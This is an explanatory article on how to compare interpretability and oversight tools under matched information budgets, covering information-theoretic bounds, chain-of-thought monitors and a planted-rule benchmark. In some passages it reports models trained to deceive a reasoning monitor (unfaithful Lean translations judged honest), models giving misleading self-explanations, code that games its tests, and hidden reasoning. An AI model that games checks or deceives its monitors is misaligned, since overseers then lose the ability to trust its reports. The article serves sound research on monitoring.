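# Matching the information budget when comparing oversight and interpretability tools

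## What is being compared, and what a budget can mean

Interpretability and oversight tools help people find out why an AI model produced a given output, or whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Some of these tools read the model's internal calculations, while others use only its input and output text. Developers already rely on these tools. For example, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the company's use of one in safety checks on two Claude models before release. Researchers often compare tools by how much each one helps someone judge the model correctly.

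The tools being compared return very different amounts of material, from a single number to a list of words to several paragraphs. If the tool that returns paragraphs wins, its method may be better, or its user may have had more information to work with. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to fix an information budget, which is a limit on what the user may receive or use. That limit can be measured in at least six units, and tools matched on one unit can still differ on another.

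*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, distinguishes between what needs explaining, the process of explaining it, and the information that process produces. When a loan-screening model refuses an application, the refusal needs explaining, a tool does the explaining, and the tool's output is the signal. The reader is the person or language model that uses the signal to make a judgement. Researchers use experiments to rank tools, but each result comes from a particular reader using a particular signal, so the score also depends on the signal's length and the reader's skill.

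### Five signals for one refused loan

In this invented example, a bank uses a language model to screen loan applications, each a form with ten fields. One applicant earns 2,900 euros a month, owes 14,000, started the current job five months ago, has missed one payment and wants 6,000 for a car. The other four fields cover age, housing, dependants and years with the bank. The model's answer is "refuse". It refuses anyone who has held their current job for less than a year and owes more than a third of a year's income (11,600 euros for this applicant), and nothing else on the form matters. The reader does not know this rule. Five tools might return the following.

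| Tool | What the reader sees | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Doubt about repayment: 0.91 | 1 number and a 3-word label |
| Feature attribution | time in job 0.41; existing debts 0.33; monthly income 0.22; missed payments 0.03; purpose of loan 0.01 | 12 words, 5 numbers |
| Sparse autoencoder | recently started employment 8.3; money owed to lenders 6.9; polite refusals in official letters 4.4; lists of personal details 3.8 | 16 words, 4 numbers |
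| Chain of thought (excerpt) | The applicant has been in this job for only five months. Debts of 14,000 come to about 40 per cent of a year's income. I could accept one of these, but not both, so the answer is refuse. | 38 words |
| Verbaliser | A credit decision is about to follow a list of personal details. Most weight falls on a new job and heavy borrowing, in a cautious, official tone. An earlier bankruptcy may weigh against the applicant. The next words probably turn the request down, perhaps with an apology or an invitation to apply again later. | 54 words |

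A probe is a small classifier that works on activations, the numbers a language model computes between reading its input and writing its answer. The usual kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the products and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Each probe detects one property, which somebody has to choose in advance and illustrate with labelled examples.

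Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the result as a list (a₁, …, aₙ), one number for each of the n tokens (words or pieces of words) in the input, and describes several ways to compute the numbers. One can delete or mask a token and measure how the output changes, or use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the model's representation of each token. LIME fits a simple model to the outputs for many altered versions of the input. Shapley methods average a token's contribution when it is added to different combinations of the other tokens. The full list is as long as the input, but for display the table adds up the scores within each field and shows only the first five totals.

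A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a few active features from a large dictionary. It outputs only which features are active and how strongly. The descriptions are typically written later by a person or a language model that has looked at the texts on which each feature is most active, so a list of described features is the product of two tools.

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The model determines its length, which can run to pages, and the reasoning need not match the calculation that produced the answer. "Rationale" is a broader term. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any free-form justification of a prediction, and some of the paper's rationales are written by a different model from the one that made the prediction.

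The verbaliser is the newest of the five. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a growing family of methods that put activations into ordinary language. One member, the activation oracle, answers a user's question about an activation, while another, the natural language autoencoder, takes no question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an autoencoder built from two modified copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into text, the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone, and training rewards a close match. The reward does not require each sentence to be true, and the tool sometimes invents details. The bankruptcy in the table illustrates this, since the form mentions none. A real description is about 500 tokens per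 activation, several times longer than the one in the table.

Probes, SAEs and verbalisers are white-box tools because they need access to the model's internals. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reserves "black-box" for tools that change only how one prompts a model or samples from it. Reading the chain of thought requires only that level of access, provided the model's operator shows it. Attribution can be black-box or white-box, because deleting words requires only the model's outputs, while computing gradients requires its weights.

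### Judging with the signal and without it

In the standard comparison, one reader judges the model without the tool's signal and then with it, or two similar readers each judge it under one of these conditions. The experimenter credits the difference to the tool. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) named the basic task forward simulation: given an input and an explanation, the reader predicts what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, as run in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), the reader sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predicts the output for an altered input. For example, the reader might predict whether a bank's model would still refuse an applicant if they had been in their job for three years.

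Hase and Bansal call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. They score explanations by how much they improve those predictions, measured as accuracy with the explanation minus accuracy without it. In their forward test, people study 16 examples along with the model's predictions, then predict its output for a fresh set of inputs. They then study the same 16 examples with explanations attached and predict for the fresh set again. Because the examples stay the same, the explanations are the main thing that changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the reader. The reader sees a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and estimates the probability that the edit would change the model's behaviour. Only the improvement over a reader with the conversation alone counts in a tool's favour.

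A signal can raise the score by giving away the answer without explaining how the model reached it, which researchers call leakage. The chain of thought in the table ends with "the answer is refuse", so a reader in a forward test could skip everything before those words. Hase and Bansal point out that LIME leaks too, because it displays a predicted probability next to its list of words. To prevent this, they explain one set of cases and test on another. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) keep the explained cases in the test and check whether a reader can name the output from the explanation alone, without the input. They compute the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then take the unweighted average so that the larger group does not dominate. They do not treat leakage as a fault in itself, since a good explanation often mentions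 the conclusion.

Leakage has little to do with length. A probe for "the model is about to refuse" would leak the whole answer in one number.

A tool can score higher just because its output is longer, though, as the loan example shows. Suppose the test asks one question about each of the ten fields: if this field alone became much more favourable to the applicant, would the model approve? Under the stipulated rule, the answer is yes for time in job, debts and income (at 6,000 euros a month, debts of 14,000 fall below a third of a year's pay) and no for the other seven. A reader with no signal who tosses a coin for each answer gets five right on average. Now suppose two readers see scores from the same run of one attribution method. The first sees only the top two fields, answers yes for both and tosses a coin for the other eight, which gives six right on average. The second sees all ten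 scores, finds three large and seven near zero, and gets all ten right. Compared with coin tossing, the short list raises accuracy by 10 percentage points and the long one by 50, even though both come from the same method.

The size of that gap depends on the reader. A reader who assumes that fields missing from a top-two list probably matter less will answer no to the other eight and score nine out of ten, missing only income. Most of the longer list's apparent advantage came from a reader who made poor use of the shorter one.

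Cutting signals to the same length is not always the right choice, because length can be part of what is being tested. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), a study of how the wording of product recommendations affects what people choose, makes this argument about statistical corrections for length. An explanation that invokes what other shoppers do is longer because it invokes them, so correcting for length would remove part of the effect under study. The loan example has the same problem. At twelve words, the attribution list is intact, but the chain of thought ends one word into its second sentence. The reader doesn't see the remark that either fact alone would be acceptable, which no other signal in the table contains.

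### Six things a budget can limit

Signal size is the easiest quantity to count, in words, tokens, features or numbers. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, match it by giving their reader models the same number of unique tokens from each type of explanation. Choosing a unit is harder when the tools are of different kinds. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how one would compare a model that is sparse in features with one that is sparse in prototypes (typical cases), and nobody can say how many attributed words equal one described feature. The size of a single signal also depends on how it is presented. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses attributions turned into prose. In that form, the list in the table might read: "The time in the job mattered most, then the debts, then the income; the missed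 payment and the purpose of the loan hardly mattered." This version has twice as many words as the list and omits the five scores.

Information about the question is a different quantity, and it depends on which question the reader faces. If the reader thinks yes and no are equally likely, the answer carries one bit, and a signal of any length can supply no more than that. The probe's 0.91 removes much of the uncertainty about whether the model will refuse, but it provides almost no information about whether three years in the job would change the outcome. The attribution list is similar in size and far more useful for that second question. The verbaliser's paragraph is more than four times as long as the list, and much of it is about tone and what comes next.

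The query budget limits how many inputs the tool or the reader may run through the model. A trained probe needs one run of the model on the application. Exact Shapley values for ten fields need 1,024 runs, one for every combination of fields present and absent, though both tools may output only a line or two. A reader with spare queries might not need either tool, since one query with "three years" in place of "five months" answers the question directly. Karvonen and colleagues restrict their readers to read-only access for this reason. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) instead holds queries equal by giving every reader the same ten inputs with the model's answers and applying each tool to those ten. The information each tool adds still varies, from a score per field to a set of described SAE features.

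Counting tool calls can hide even larger differences. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiment, each reader with a tool may call it up to five times. A call to the activation oracle answers one question. A call to the SAE returns 15 described features at each of up to 32 positions in the text, or up to 480 descriptions in total. A call to the natural language autoencoder returns up to 32 descriptions, which would total 16,000 tokens at 500 tokens each.

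The tools differ by several orders of magnitude in how much computing they use. A linear probe takes one multiplication for each number in the activation, whereas a verbaliser runs an entire language model to write its paragraph. Training also takes different amounts of computing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed a day and a half on 16 high-end processors for the main training stage of a verbaliser for Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. A comparison can count that computing in full against the tool or spread it over all later uses, and such accounting choices can change which tool had the larger budget. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), which compares methods for making tests of AI models more lifelike, capped one method at 235 turns to match another's spending. The capped method's measured cost was then 0.59 to 0.81 times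 its budget, depending on the model under test. Under a corrected accounting, it had 1.1 to 1.3 times as much computing as the other method.

How much time a reader has depends on the setting. Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast a decision at a hospital bedside with a scientist who has hours to inspect a result. Word count is a poor measure of the time a reader needs, because some signals take work to use. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) points out that to predict an output from attribution scores, a person has to multiply each input by its score and add up the products, so a reader with a limited "cognitive budget" has reason to prefer a short list. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) accordingly counts operations. In the loan case, the SAE's 16 words take less time to read than the chain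 of thought's 38, but the reader must still work out what "polite refusals in official letters" has to do with this applicant. For a language model, the nearest equivalent of time is the text it generates while it thinks. Sheshadri and colleagues let their investigating agent write 25,000 tokens and don't count the tools' outputs, which equalizes the agent's own effort across tools but not the amount of material it is given.

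Knowledge from training is the hardest quantity to equalise, because the reader and the tool both already have it. Any language model has read enough about credit to guess, even with no signal, that an applicant with a new job and heavy debts will be refused. Poché and colleagues warn that such a reader can score well by solving the task itself and ignoring what the model under study does. Hase and Bansal guard against this by balancing cases in which that model is right with cases in which it is wrong.

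On the tool's side, a verbaliser starts as a copy of the model under study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that, in an experiment on a model with a deliberately implanted motive, their verbaliser's starting weights already carried implicit knowledge of the documents that had helped to implant it, although the verbaliser was never trained on them. A probe produces one number, which is useful because people labelled the examples it was trained on. Even if an experimenter limited each loan tool to one line of output and one run of the model, the probe would still draw on, say, two thousand labelled applications, and the verbaliser on a copy of the bank's model.

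## Theory: how far extra information can raise a score

In the loan example, a reader who saw ten attribution scores beat a reader who saw two, although both sets came from the same method. Information theory sets an upper limit on such gains. It measures in bits how much a signal adds to a reader's knowledge, regardless of the signal's length. It also gives the highest accuracy that a reader who uses every signal perfectly can reach with a given number of bits. Real readers use signals imperfectly, and some do worse with a signal than without it, so a second body of theory covers readers of limited ability.

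### Measuring what a signal adds

Let Y be the answer to a yes/no question, such as whether the bank's model would refuse a new applicant. The entropy H(Y) measures a reader's uncertainty about it: one bit if the two answers are equally likely, less if one is likelier, and zero if the reader is certain. If K stands for everything the reader already knows, H(Y | K) is the average uncertainty left over. A new signal W reduces this to H(Y | K, W), and the conditional mutual information is the size of the reduction:

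I(Y; W | K) = H(Y | K) − H(Y | K, W)

I(Y; W | K) is the average amount by which W lowers the uncertainty about Y for a reader who already has K. It also equals the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the reader's probabilities for Y before and after seeing W. This divergence is zero if the probabilities stay the same and grows as they differ more. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

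What the reader already knows, K, makes a large difference when comparing tools. If the reader already has a chain of thought that correctly states the bank's whole rule, attribution scores that point to the same fields add zero bits, even if they would be informative alone. Prior knowledge can also make a signal more informative. For example, a signal that reads "fields 3 and 7" is useful only to someone who knows how the tool numbers the fields.

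### A ceiling for the ideal reader

Zhong and colleagues use this quantity to limit what a white-box tool can contribute in their benchmark of models with planted decision rules. Their reader starts with D, a transcript of inputs and the model's answers, and V, an explanation that the model itself gave when prompted. W is the white-box tool's signal, X is a fresh input, and Y is the model's yes or no to X. Write A(D, V) for the highest accuracy that any method of prediction could reach from D, V and X, and A(D, V, W) for the highest accuracy with W as well. Their proposition, with information in nats, is:

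0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √( I(Y; W | D, V, X) / 2 )

The gain cannot be negative, because an ideal reader can always ignore W. If W adds no information about Y beyond what D, V and X already provide, the gain is zero.

A small example shows how the proof of the upper limit works. Suppose the reader puts the probability of a refusal at 0.6 based on D, V and X. W has two equally likely forms, one that raises this probability to 0.9 and one that lowers it to 0.3.

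The proof starts from the Bayes classifier, which makes the best possible guess by picking the likelier answer. If the probability of a refusal is η, the classifier is right with probability max(η, 1 − η) = ½ + |η − ½|. Without W, the reader in the example is right 60 per cent of the time. With W, the reader is right 90 per cent of the time after the first form and 70 per cent after the second (by answering "approve"). That averages 80 per cent, a gain of 20 points.

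Zhong and colleagues then replace the gain with the average distance that W moves η, which is at least as large and easier to handle. In the example, W moves η by 0.3 in either direction, so this distance is 30 points, ten more than the gain. The difference comes from the second form of W, which lowers η from 0.6 to 0.3. The fall from 0.6 to 0.4 reverses the reader's answer but leaves the chance of being right at 60 per cent, so only the further fall to 0.3 improves it.

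For a yes/no question, the distance η moves is the total variation distance between the reader's old and new probabilities. Pinsker's inequality limits this distance to the square root of half the KL divergence. The two divergences here are 0.226 and 0.184 nats, which give limits of 33.6 and 30.3 points, or 31.98 on average. The square root is concave, so by Jensen's inequality an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average. The average divergence, 0.205 nats, is the conditional mutual information. The square root of half of it is 0.3202, so the gain can be at most 32.02 points, compared with a true gain of 20.

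Because of the square root, small gains need very little information. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments on models trained to give no explanation, the best tool raised accuracy from 75.0 to 79.7 per cent. Setting 0.047 equal to √(I/2) gives I = 2 × 0.047², so even an ideal reader would need at least about 0.0044 nats (0.0064 bits) per question to make that gain.

That figure is a minimum, and the information actually needed depends on how confident the reader is at the start. If the reader begins at even odds on every question, a signal that shifts each estimate to 0.547 or 0.453 raises the score by the 4.7 points and contains almost exactly 0.0044 nats. If the reader begins 75 per cent sure on every question, the score changes only when a signal is strong enough to change which answer is likelier. The least informative signal that does so often enough to add 4.7 points contains about 0.058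 nats, thirteen times as much but still less than a tenth of a bit.

The readers in the experiment were language models, so their 4.7-point gain does not measure how much information the tool's signal contained. Part of the gain may have come from scores that drew the reader's attention to a pattern already in the transcript, which an ideal reader would have found unaided. The arithmetic still matters when comparing tools, because a lead of a few points, the size of many published differences, could come from a difference in disclosed information far too small to notice by inspecting the signals.

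### Length caps information without measuring it

Each token from a language model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens can carry up to log₂ 128,000, or about 17 bits, so a text of 130 tokens can carry up to about 2,200 bits. Ordinary prose carries far fewer, because grammar and context make each word partly predictable. However many bits a text carries, at most one can count towards the answer to a yes/no question. If the question is whether the model will refuse or approve, a single flag that is 1 whenever it will refuse and 0 whenever it will approve is enough to answer it.

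So a signal can give no more information about an answer than the signal's capacity or the reader's remaining uncertainty, whichever is lower. Sometimes capacity is lower. The ten questions about the loan model, one per field, have 1,024 possible sets of answers, or ten bits if all are equally likely. A probe score with two decimals has 101 possible values, or 6.7 bits, so one such score could not settle all ten questions, whatever property the probe detected. A single token from the vocabulary above has more than enough capacity to settle all ten, provided that the reader knows a code that assigns a token to each set of answers.

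Most text signals are therefore long enough that their capacity far exceeds what a short list of yes/no questions could use. Of two 130-token texts, one may supply the full bit needed to answer a question and the other none of it, and trimming a 500-token description to 130 tokens may remove all of the relevant information or none. Matching signals on length makes their capacities equal but doesn't show how much of that capacity either tool used. Any justification for length matching has to rest on the reader's limits, because reading takes effort and a limited reader can miss the relevant sentence among the others.

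### The parallel bound for chain-of-thought monitors

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, derive a similar limit for monitors, language models that read another model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. X is now the prompt, C the chain of thought, O the final output, and Y some attribute of the output, such as whether a program solves the task or merely games its tests. The monitor sees X and C but not O. Let δ be the accuracy of an ideal monitor with the prompt and the chain of thought, minus that of an ideal monitor with the prompt alone. Then:

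0 ≤ δ ≤ √( 2 · I(Y; C | X) )

For the same amount of information, this limit is twice as high as the one for white-box tools because the two proofs measure a change of belief differently. Anwar and colleagues use the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all the answers. If the probability of a refusal rises by 0.3 and that of an approval falls by 0.3, the L1 distance is 0.6. Total variation, which the white-box proof uses, is half of that, or 0.3. Pinsker's inequality therefore gives a limit twice as large for the L1 distance.

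The tighter limit also holds for chain-of-thought monitors, because the gain from switching to a better answer never exceeds the total variation distance, however many answers there are. The choice of formula matters most when there is a lot of information. For one bit, the looser formula allows a gain of 118 points, which is impossible. The tighter one allows 59, and the true maximum for a balanced yes/no question is 50.

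Anwar and colleagues also work backwards from a target accuracy to the information a monitor needs. They use Fano's inequality, which limits how much uncertainty can remain at a given accuracy. If an attribute is present half the time and the prompt gives no hint of it, a monitor needs at least 0.53 bits about it from the chain of thought to be right 90 per cent of the time, and 1 bit to be right every time. The minimum rises by 0.47 bits between 90 and 100 per cent accuracy, but by less than 0.01 bits between 50 and 55 per cent.

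A chain of thought can also be informative about the wrong thing. The information it gives about the output splits exactly into two parts:

I(O; C | X) = I(Y; C | X) + I(O; C | Y, X)

The first part concerns the attribute the monitor is looking for, and the second concerns everything else about the output. If a model spends three pages planning a program's layout and variable names, those pages contain a lot of information about the program but perhaps none about whether it games its tests. This is why Anwar and colleagues call information about the output necessary but not sufficient for monitoring.

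#### Two errors of real monitors

An ideal monitor would know exactly which outputs tend to follow a given chain of thought and how to judge each one. A real monitor approximates both. Anwar and colleagues call the first error the information gap, which is the average KL divergence between the outputs the model tends to produce and the outputs the monitor expects after reading the reasoning. The second is elicitation error, the average divergence between the correct judgement of an output and the monitor's own. The real monitor's accuracy falls short of the ideal by at most the square root of twice the sum of these two errors.

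Suppose the monitor in the loan case must flag decisions that break the bank's lending policy. If it misreads "I could accept one of these, but not both" and predicts an approval, it has an information gap. If it correctly predicts a refusal but misapplies the policy, it makes an elicitation error.

The information gap and elicitation error also have different remedies. A monitor that better predicts the model's behaviour has a smaller information gap, and a copy of the model acting as its own monitor has none. Reducing the gap helps if the model has learned to hide its meaning in innocent-looking text. Reducing elicitation error requires a more capable monitor, more computing time, or a better way of asking for the judgement. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for now, because current models have little ability to hide reasoning in this way. The typical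 failures they cite are monitors that accept a misleading rationalisation or follow instructions planted in the text.

These errors are why a longer signal can make predictions worse. Anwar and colleagues prove that adding text to a chain of thought, without removing any, never makes an ideal monitor's predictions worse. They note that a real monitor may do worse if the new text is harder to decode than the old.

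One of their experiments shows that a reader can fall far short of the ideal, and that extra material can make its verdicts worse. They trained a model to translate mathematical statements into Lean, a formal language, and rewarded it for translations that compiled and for reasoning that a monitor judged honest. By the end of training, 98.4 per cent of its translations compiled without faithfully expressing the original statement, and only 0.8 per cent of the monitor's verdicts were right. A monitor that ignored the reasoning and flagged everything would have been right about 98 per cent of the time. This is an extreme case, since training had shaped the text to deceive this particular monitor.

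### Readers of limited ability

Herbert Simon studied the difference between having information and being able to use it. Waszek (2022), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*, traces his interest to a 1970s debate over whether the mind contains anything like images. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, applied the distinction to problems on paper. They call two representations informationally equivalent if everything in each can be inferred from the other. The two are also computationally equivalent if any inference that is quick and easy from one is quick and easy from the other.

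Larkin and Simon's simplest example has three pulleys, two weights and some ropes, and asks for the ratio of the weights when the system balances. They write the problem as a list of statements, such as which rope a weight hangs from, and trace the steps of a solver that searches the list in order. The solver makes seven inferences and considers 138 items along the way. The first inference alone takes 25, because the solver has to search the whole list to confirm that the first weight has no second rope. Larkin and Simon then index the same statements by location, as a diagram does. The solver now looks only at the current location and those next to it, and reaches the same answer, five to one, with almost none of the searching.

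Two of their observations apply directly to signals about models. Searching a list takes longer as the list grows, so entries that an ideal reader would skip instantly slow a real reader down. The right form also depends on the reader's training. Diagrams, for example, are largely useless to physics students who have not learned to draw inferences from them. An attribution list sorted by score and the same list in the order of the application form are informationally equivalent, but a hurried reader will do better with the sorted one. A comparison that gave one tool a sorted list and its rival an unsorted one would therefore be unfair, even if the lists matched in length and information.

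In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) consider a decision-maker who sees a case, a model's prediction, and an explanation that a tool computes from the case and prediction. They show that the explanation adds nothing if the decision-maker is ideal. Their proof uses David Blackwell's theorem on comparing sources of information, which implies that an explanation computed from information the decision-maker already has can't be worth more than that information. People who decide better with such an explanation must therefore have been making poor use of the case.

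The ideal decision-maker's score is still an upper limit. In an example based on hospital records and chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues calculate that perfect use of the patient's data would raise the expected score by about 0.12, roughly a quarter above the score of a decision made from base rates alone. An explanation of any length could therefore add at most that much for a doctor with no other information.

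The same argument applies to white-box tools. Given the model's weights and inputs, an ideal reader could compute any attribution score or SAE activation, so those signals would be redundant. A tool could add information only if its builders drew on another source, such as the labelled examples used to train a probe. By this standard, the best signal is always a complete copy of the weights, which no person can read. Bounds on ideal readers can therefore show that a gain is impossible, but ranking real tools requires a measure that accounts for the reader's limits.

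### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply such a measure. They begin with a predictive family, the set of all prediction methods open to a certain kind of reader, here called F. Each method f takes a signal s, or no signal (∅), and returns a probability for every possible answer. The family must satisfy a condition called optional ignorance: if some method in it can arrive at a set of probabilities after seeing a signal, another method in it gives those same probabilities whatever the signal says. In other words, the reader is free to ignore the signal. The definitions are then:

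H_F(Y | S) = the lowest average of −log f[s](y) that any f in F can reach

H_F(Y | ∅) = the lowest average of −log f[∅](y) that any f in F can reach

I_F(S → Y) = H_F(Y | ∅) − H_F(Y | S)

The expression −log f[s](y) is a penalty that grows as the method gives less probability to the answer y that turns out to be true. Usable information, I_F, is the amount by which the signal lowers the best average penalty within the reader's reach. If F contains every conceivable method, it equals ordinary mutual information. (The literature often calls it V-information, after the letter Xu and colleagues use for the family.)

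Their main example is an encrypted message. Anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so in the ordinary sense it contains as much information as the plain text. A human reader can use almost none of that information until the message is decrypted, so decryption creates usable information. Ordinary mutual information cannot increase this way because, by the data processing inequality, computing on a signal never adds to the information it carries about anything else. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, a 2026 paper, makes a similar point about representations inside models. A representation that encodes an answer in a highly nonlinear form can contain a lot of information, little of it usable.

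A longer signal can score higher with a limited reader even if it discloses nothing new. Suppose a tool gives two lines about the loan model. The first states whether the applicant passes a certain test, and the second states whether the model approves those who pass or those who fail. If all four combinations are equally likely, the two lines together determine the decision and give an ideal reader one bit. A reader who can use only one line at a time gets nothing, because either line alone leaves the odds even. If the tool adds a third line, "approve", the ideal reader gains nothing more, but the limited reader gains the whole bit because the tool has done a step of reasoning that this reader could not do.

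Anwar and colleagues use the same idea to explain why real monitors sometimes do better with the chain of thought than with the output. In their setup, the output and the prompt together contain all the information about the attribute, so an ideal monitor could not do better by reading the reasoning instead. But the reasoning may spell out a plan that a limited monitor would struggle to reconstruct from finished code. They prove that a real monitor does better with the reasoning if the reasoning's advantage in usable information is larger than the two real monitors' combined shortfall from the best methods in their family.

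Like mutual information, usable information is never negative, because optional ignorance lets the best method in the family disregard a useless signal. But a signal can still make some readers less accurate on some questions. *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, a 2026 paper, restates a version of the measure for single cases, which is negative when the model would have predicted better without the signal. An actual reader also may not be the best method in its family. A language model that treats the verbaliser's invented bankruptcy as true loses accuracy, even though it could have ignored that sentence.

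A stronger reader does not always get more out of a signal. Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging the family can lower the best penalty but never raise it, and this holds both with the signal and without it. The difference between the two penalties can grow if the reader learns to combine the two lines about the loan model, or shrink if the reader learns to predict the model's decisions from the application alone. Any estimate of usable information in bits therefore describes a signal and a reader together, and a tool that helps one language model may add almost nothing for its successor, even if the tool's output stays the same.

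## Planted-rule tests in which every tool sees the same queries

If a score depends on both the signal and the reader, a fair comparison of tools has to keep the reader and all other evidence the same. Zhong and colleagues built the Pando benchmark to do this. They fine-tuned (trained further) 720 copies of a small language model, each to follow its own hidden decision rule, and had one reader predict each copy's decisions. The reader always sees ten inputs with that copy's answers, plus the output of at most one tool on the same inputs. Because the researchers planted the rules, they can check both the reader's predictions and its account of the rule.

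### Hidden rules with honest, missing or misleading explanations

Each model answers yes or no in one of three settings: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request to an AI system violates policy. Every input has ten named fields. Five have two possible values (for example, a car is new or used), and five are whole numbers (such as the car's price). The rule is a decision tree, which checks one field after another until it reaches a yes or a no. A tree of depth one checks a single field, as in "yes if the car is used". A tree of depth four checks four fields on every path and has 16 endpoints.

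Zhong and colleagues trained 20 models for each combination of setting, tree depth (one to four) and type of explanation. They started from Google's Gemma-2-2B and kept only the copies that followed their rule on more than 95 per cent of fresh inputs. A third of the models learned to give only the decision. Another third learned to add a short, faithful explanation that names fields in the true rule. The rest learned to add a misleading explanation, taken from a second tree that shares no fields with the true one. For example, a model that decides by whether logging is on might explain its answer by whether the user has access to tools.

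The three types of explanation address what the paper calls the elicitation confounder. Suppose an auditor with an SAE discovers that the bank's loan model uses time in the job, and an auditor without one misses it. If only the first auditor also had the model's own explanation of its decisions, the SAE may get the credit for something that asking the model would have revealed. This is why the paper's upper limit on what a white-box tool can add assumes a reader who already has the model's explanation.

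The researchers obtain that explanation by prefilling the model's reply with the answer it gave and the word "because", then letting the model write up to ten more tokens. Only one version of the reader gets this text, so prefilling serves as a black-box tool to compare with the white-box tools.

### One reader in two stages

The reader consists of two language models. GPT-5.1 receives the ten inputs and answers, along with any tool output, and writes a decision rule. GPT-4.1 receives only that rule and applies it to 90 other inputs. The score is the share of those 90 on which GPT-4.1's prediction matches the fine-tuned model's answer. Both stages use the same basic prompts for every tool.

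This arrangement prevents leakage because the tools run only on the ten inputs whose answers the reader already knows. It also means that a tool gets credit only for useful information in its signal that ends up in a written rule.

Among the white-box tools, the gradient method measures how sensitive the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" is to each input token. Relevance patching (RelP) also works backwards from the output in a single pass, but it replaces the gradient with a relevance signal that conserves attribution from one layer to the next (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026). For both methods, the researchers add up the token scores within each field. The logit lens converts the activation at each layer into the tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. The SAE tool lists features by their influence on the answer and describes each one. Circuit tracing draws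 a graph of features with weighted links from the input to the answer.

### Accuracy and the fields behind it

The table shows averages over 240 models in each condition, all with ten queries. Accuracy is the share of correct predictions, and random guessing would get 50 per cent. Field F1 measures how well the reader identified the fields that matter, and is calculated as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Precision is the share of the fields named in the reader's rule that matter, and recall is the share of the fields that matter named in the rule.

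| Added to the ten answers | Accuracy: no explanation | Accuracy: faithful | Accuracy: misleading | Field F1: no explanation | Field F1: faithful | Field F1: misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 | 75.7 | 75.6 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 | 71.4 | 73.7 |
| Prefilled explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 | 80.5 | 56.2 |
| SAE | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 | 58.2 | 64.7 |
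| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 | 60.4 | 65.1 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 | 57.0 | 65.6 |
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 | 60.1 | 64.2 |

Ten tokens of explanation per query do at least as well as any white-box tool when the models explain themselves honestly, but leave the reader slightly worse off than having no tool when the explanations mislead. With misleading explanations, the reader named decoy fields in 21.8 per cent of cases, against 15.2 per cent expected by chance. Readers with white-box tools showed no such bias, but they never saw the misleading text.

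RelP and gradients are the only white-box tools that help in all three conditions. RelP adds 4.7 points to the no-tool reader's accuracy when explanations are missing and 3.7 when they mislead. The SAE, the logit lens and circuit tracing range from 2.3 points below the no-tool reader to half a point above it.

The 90 per cent confidence intervals for accuracy extend about two points either side, so those for gradients and for no tool overlap. But each row has its own interval, which includes the large variation between easy and hard rules. Since every tool was tested on the same models and queries, the gaps between tools are probably less uncertain than one would infer from these intervals.

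In the condition without explanations, a model can still reveal something about its rule when prompted. Models that never learned to explain themselves mostly add nothing to the prefilled reply or invent reasons, but the developers found that the text is sometimes relevant to the rule. This may be why prefilling scores 1.4 points higher than using no tool in that condition.

In the condition without explanations, RelP leads by 16.8 points on field F1 but only 4.7 on accuracy. This gap arises because knowing which fields matter isn't enough to know the whole rule. An attribution score can show that price matters without showing the price at which the decision changes. A depth-four tree also checks fields at 15 nodes, and its numeric thresholds can differ between branches. At that depth, RelP leads by 22.7 points on field F1 but only 3.6 on accuracy.

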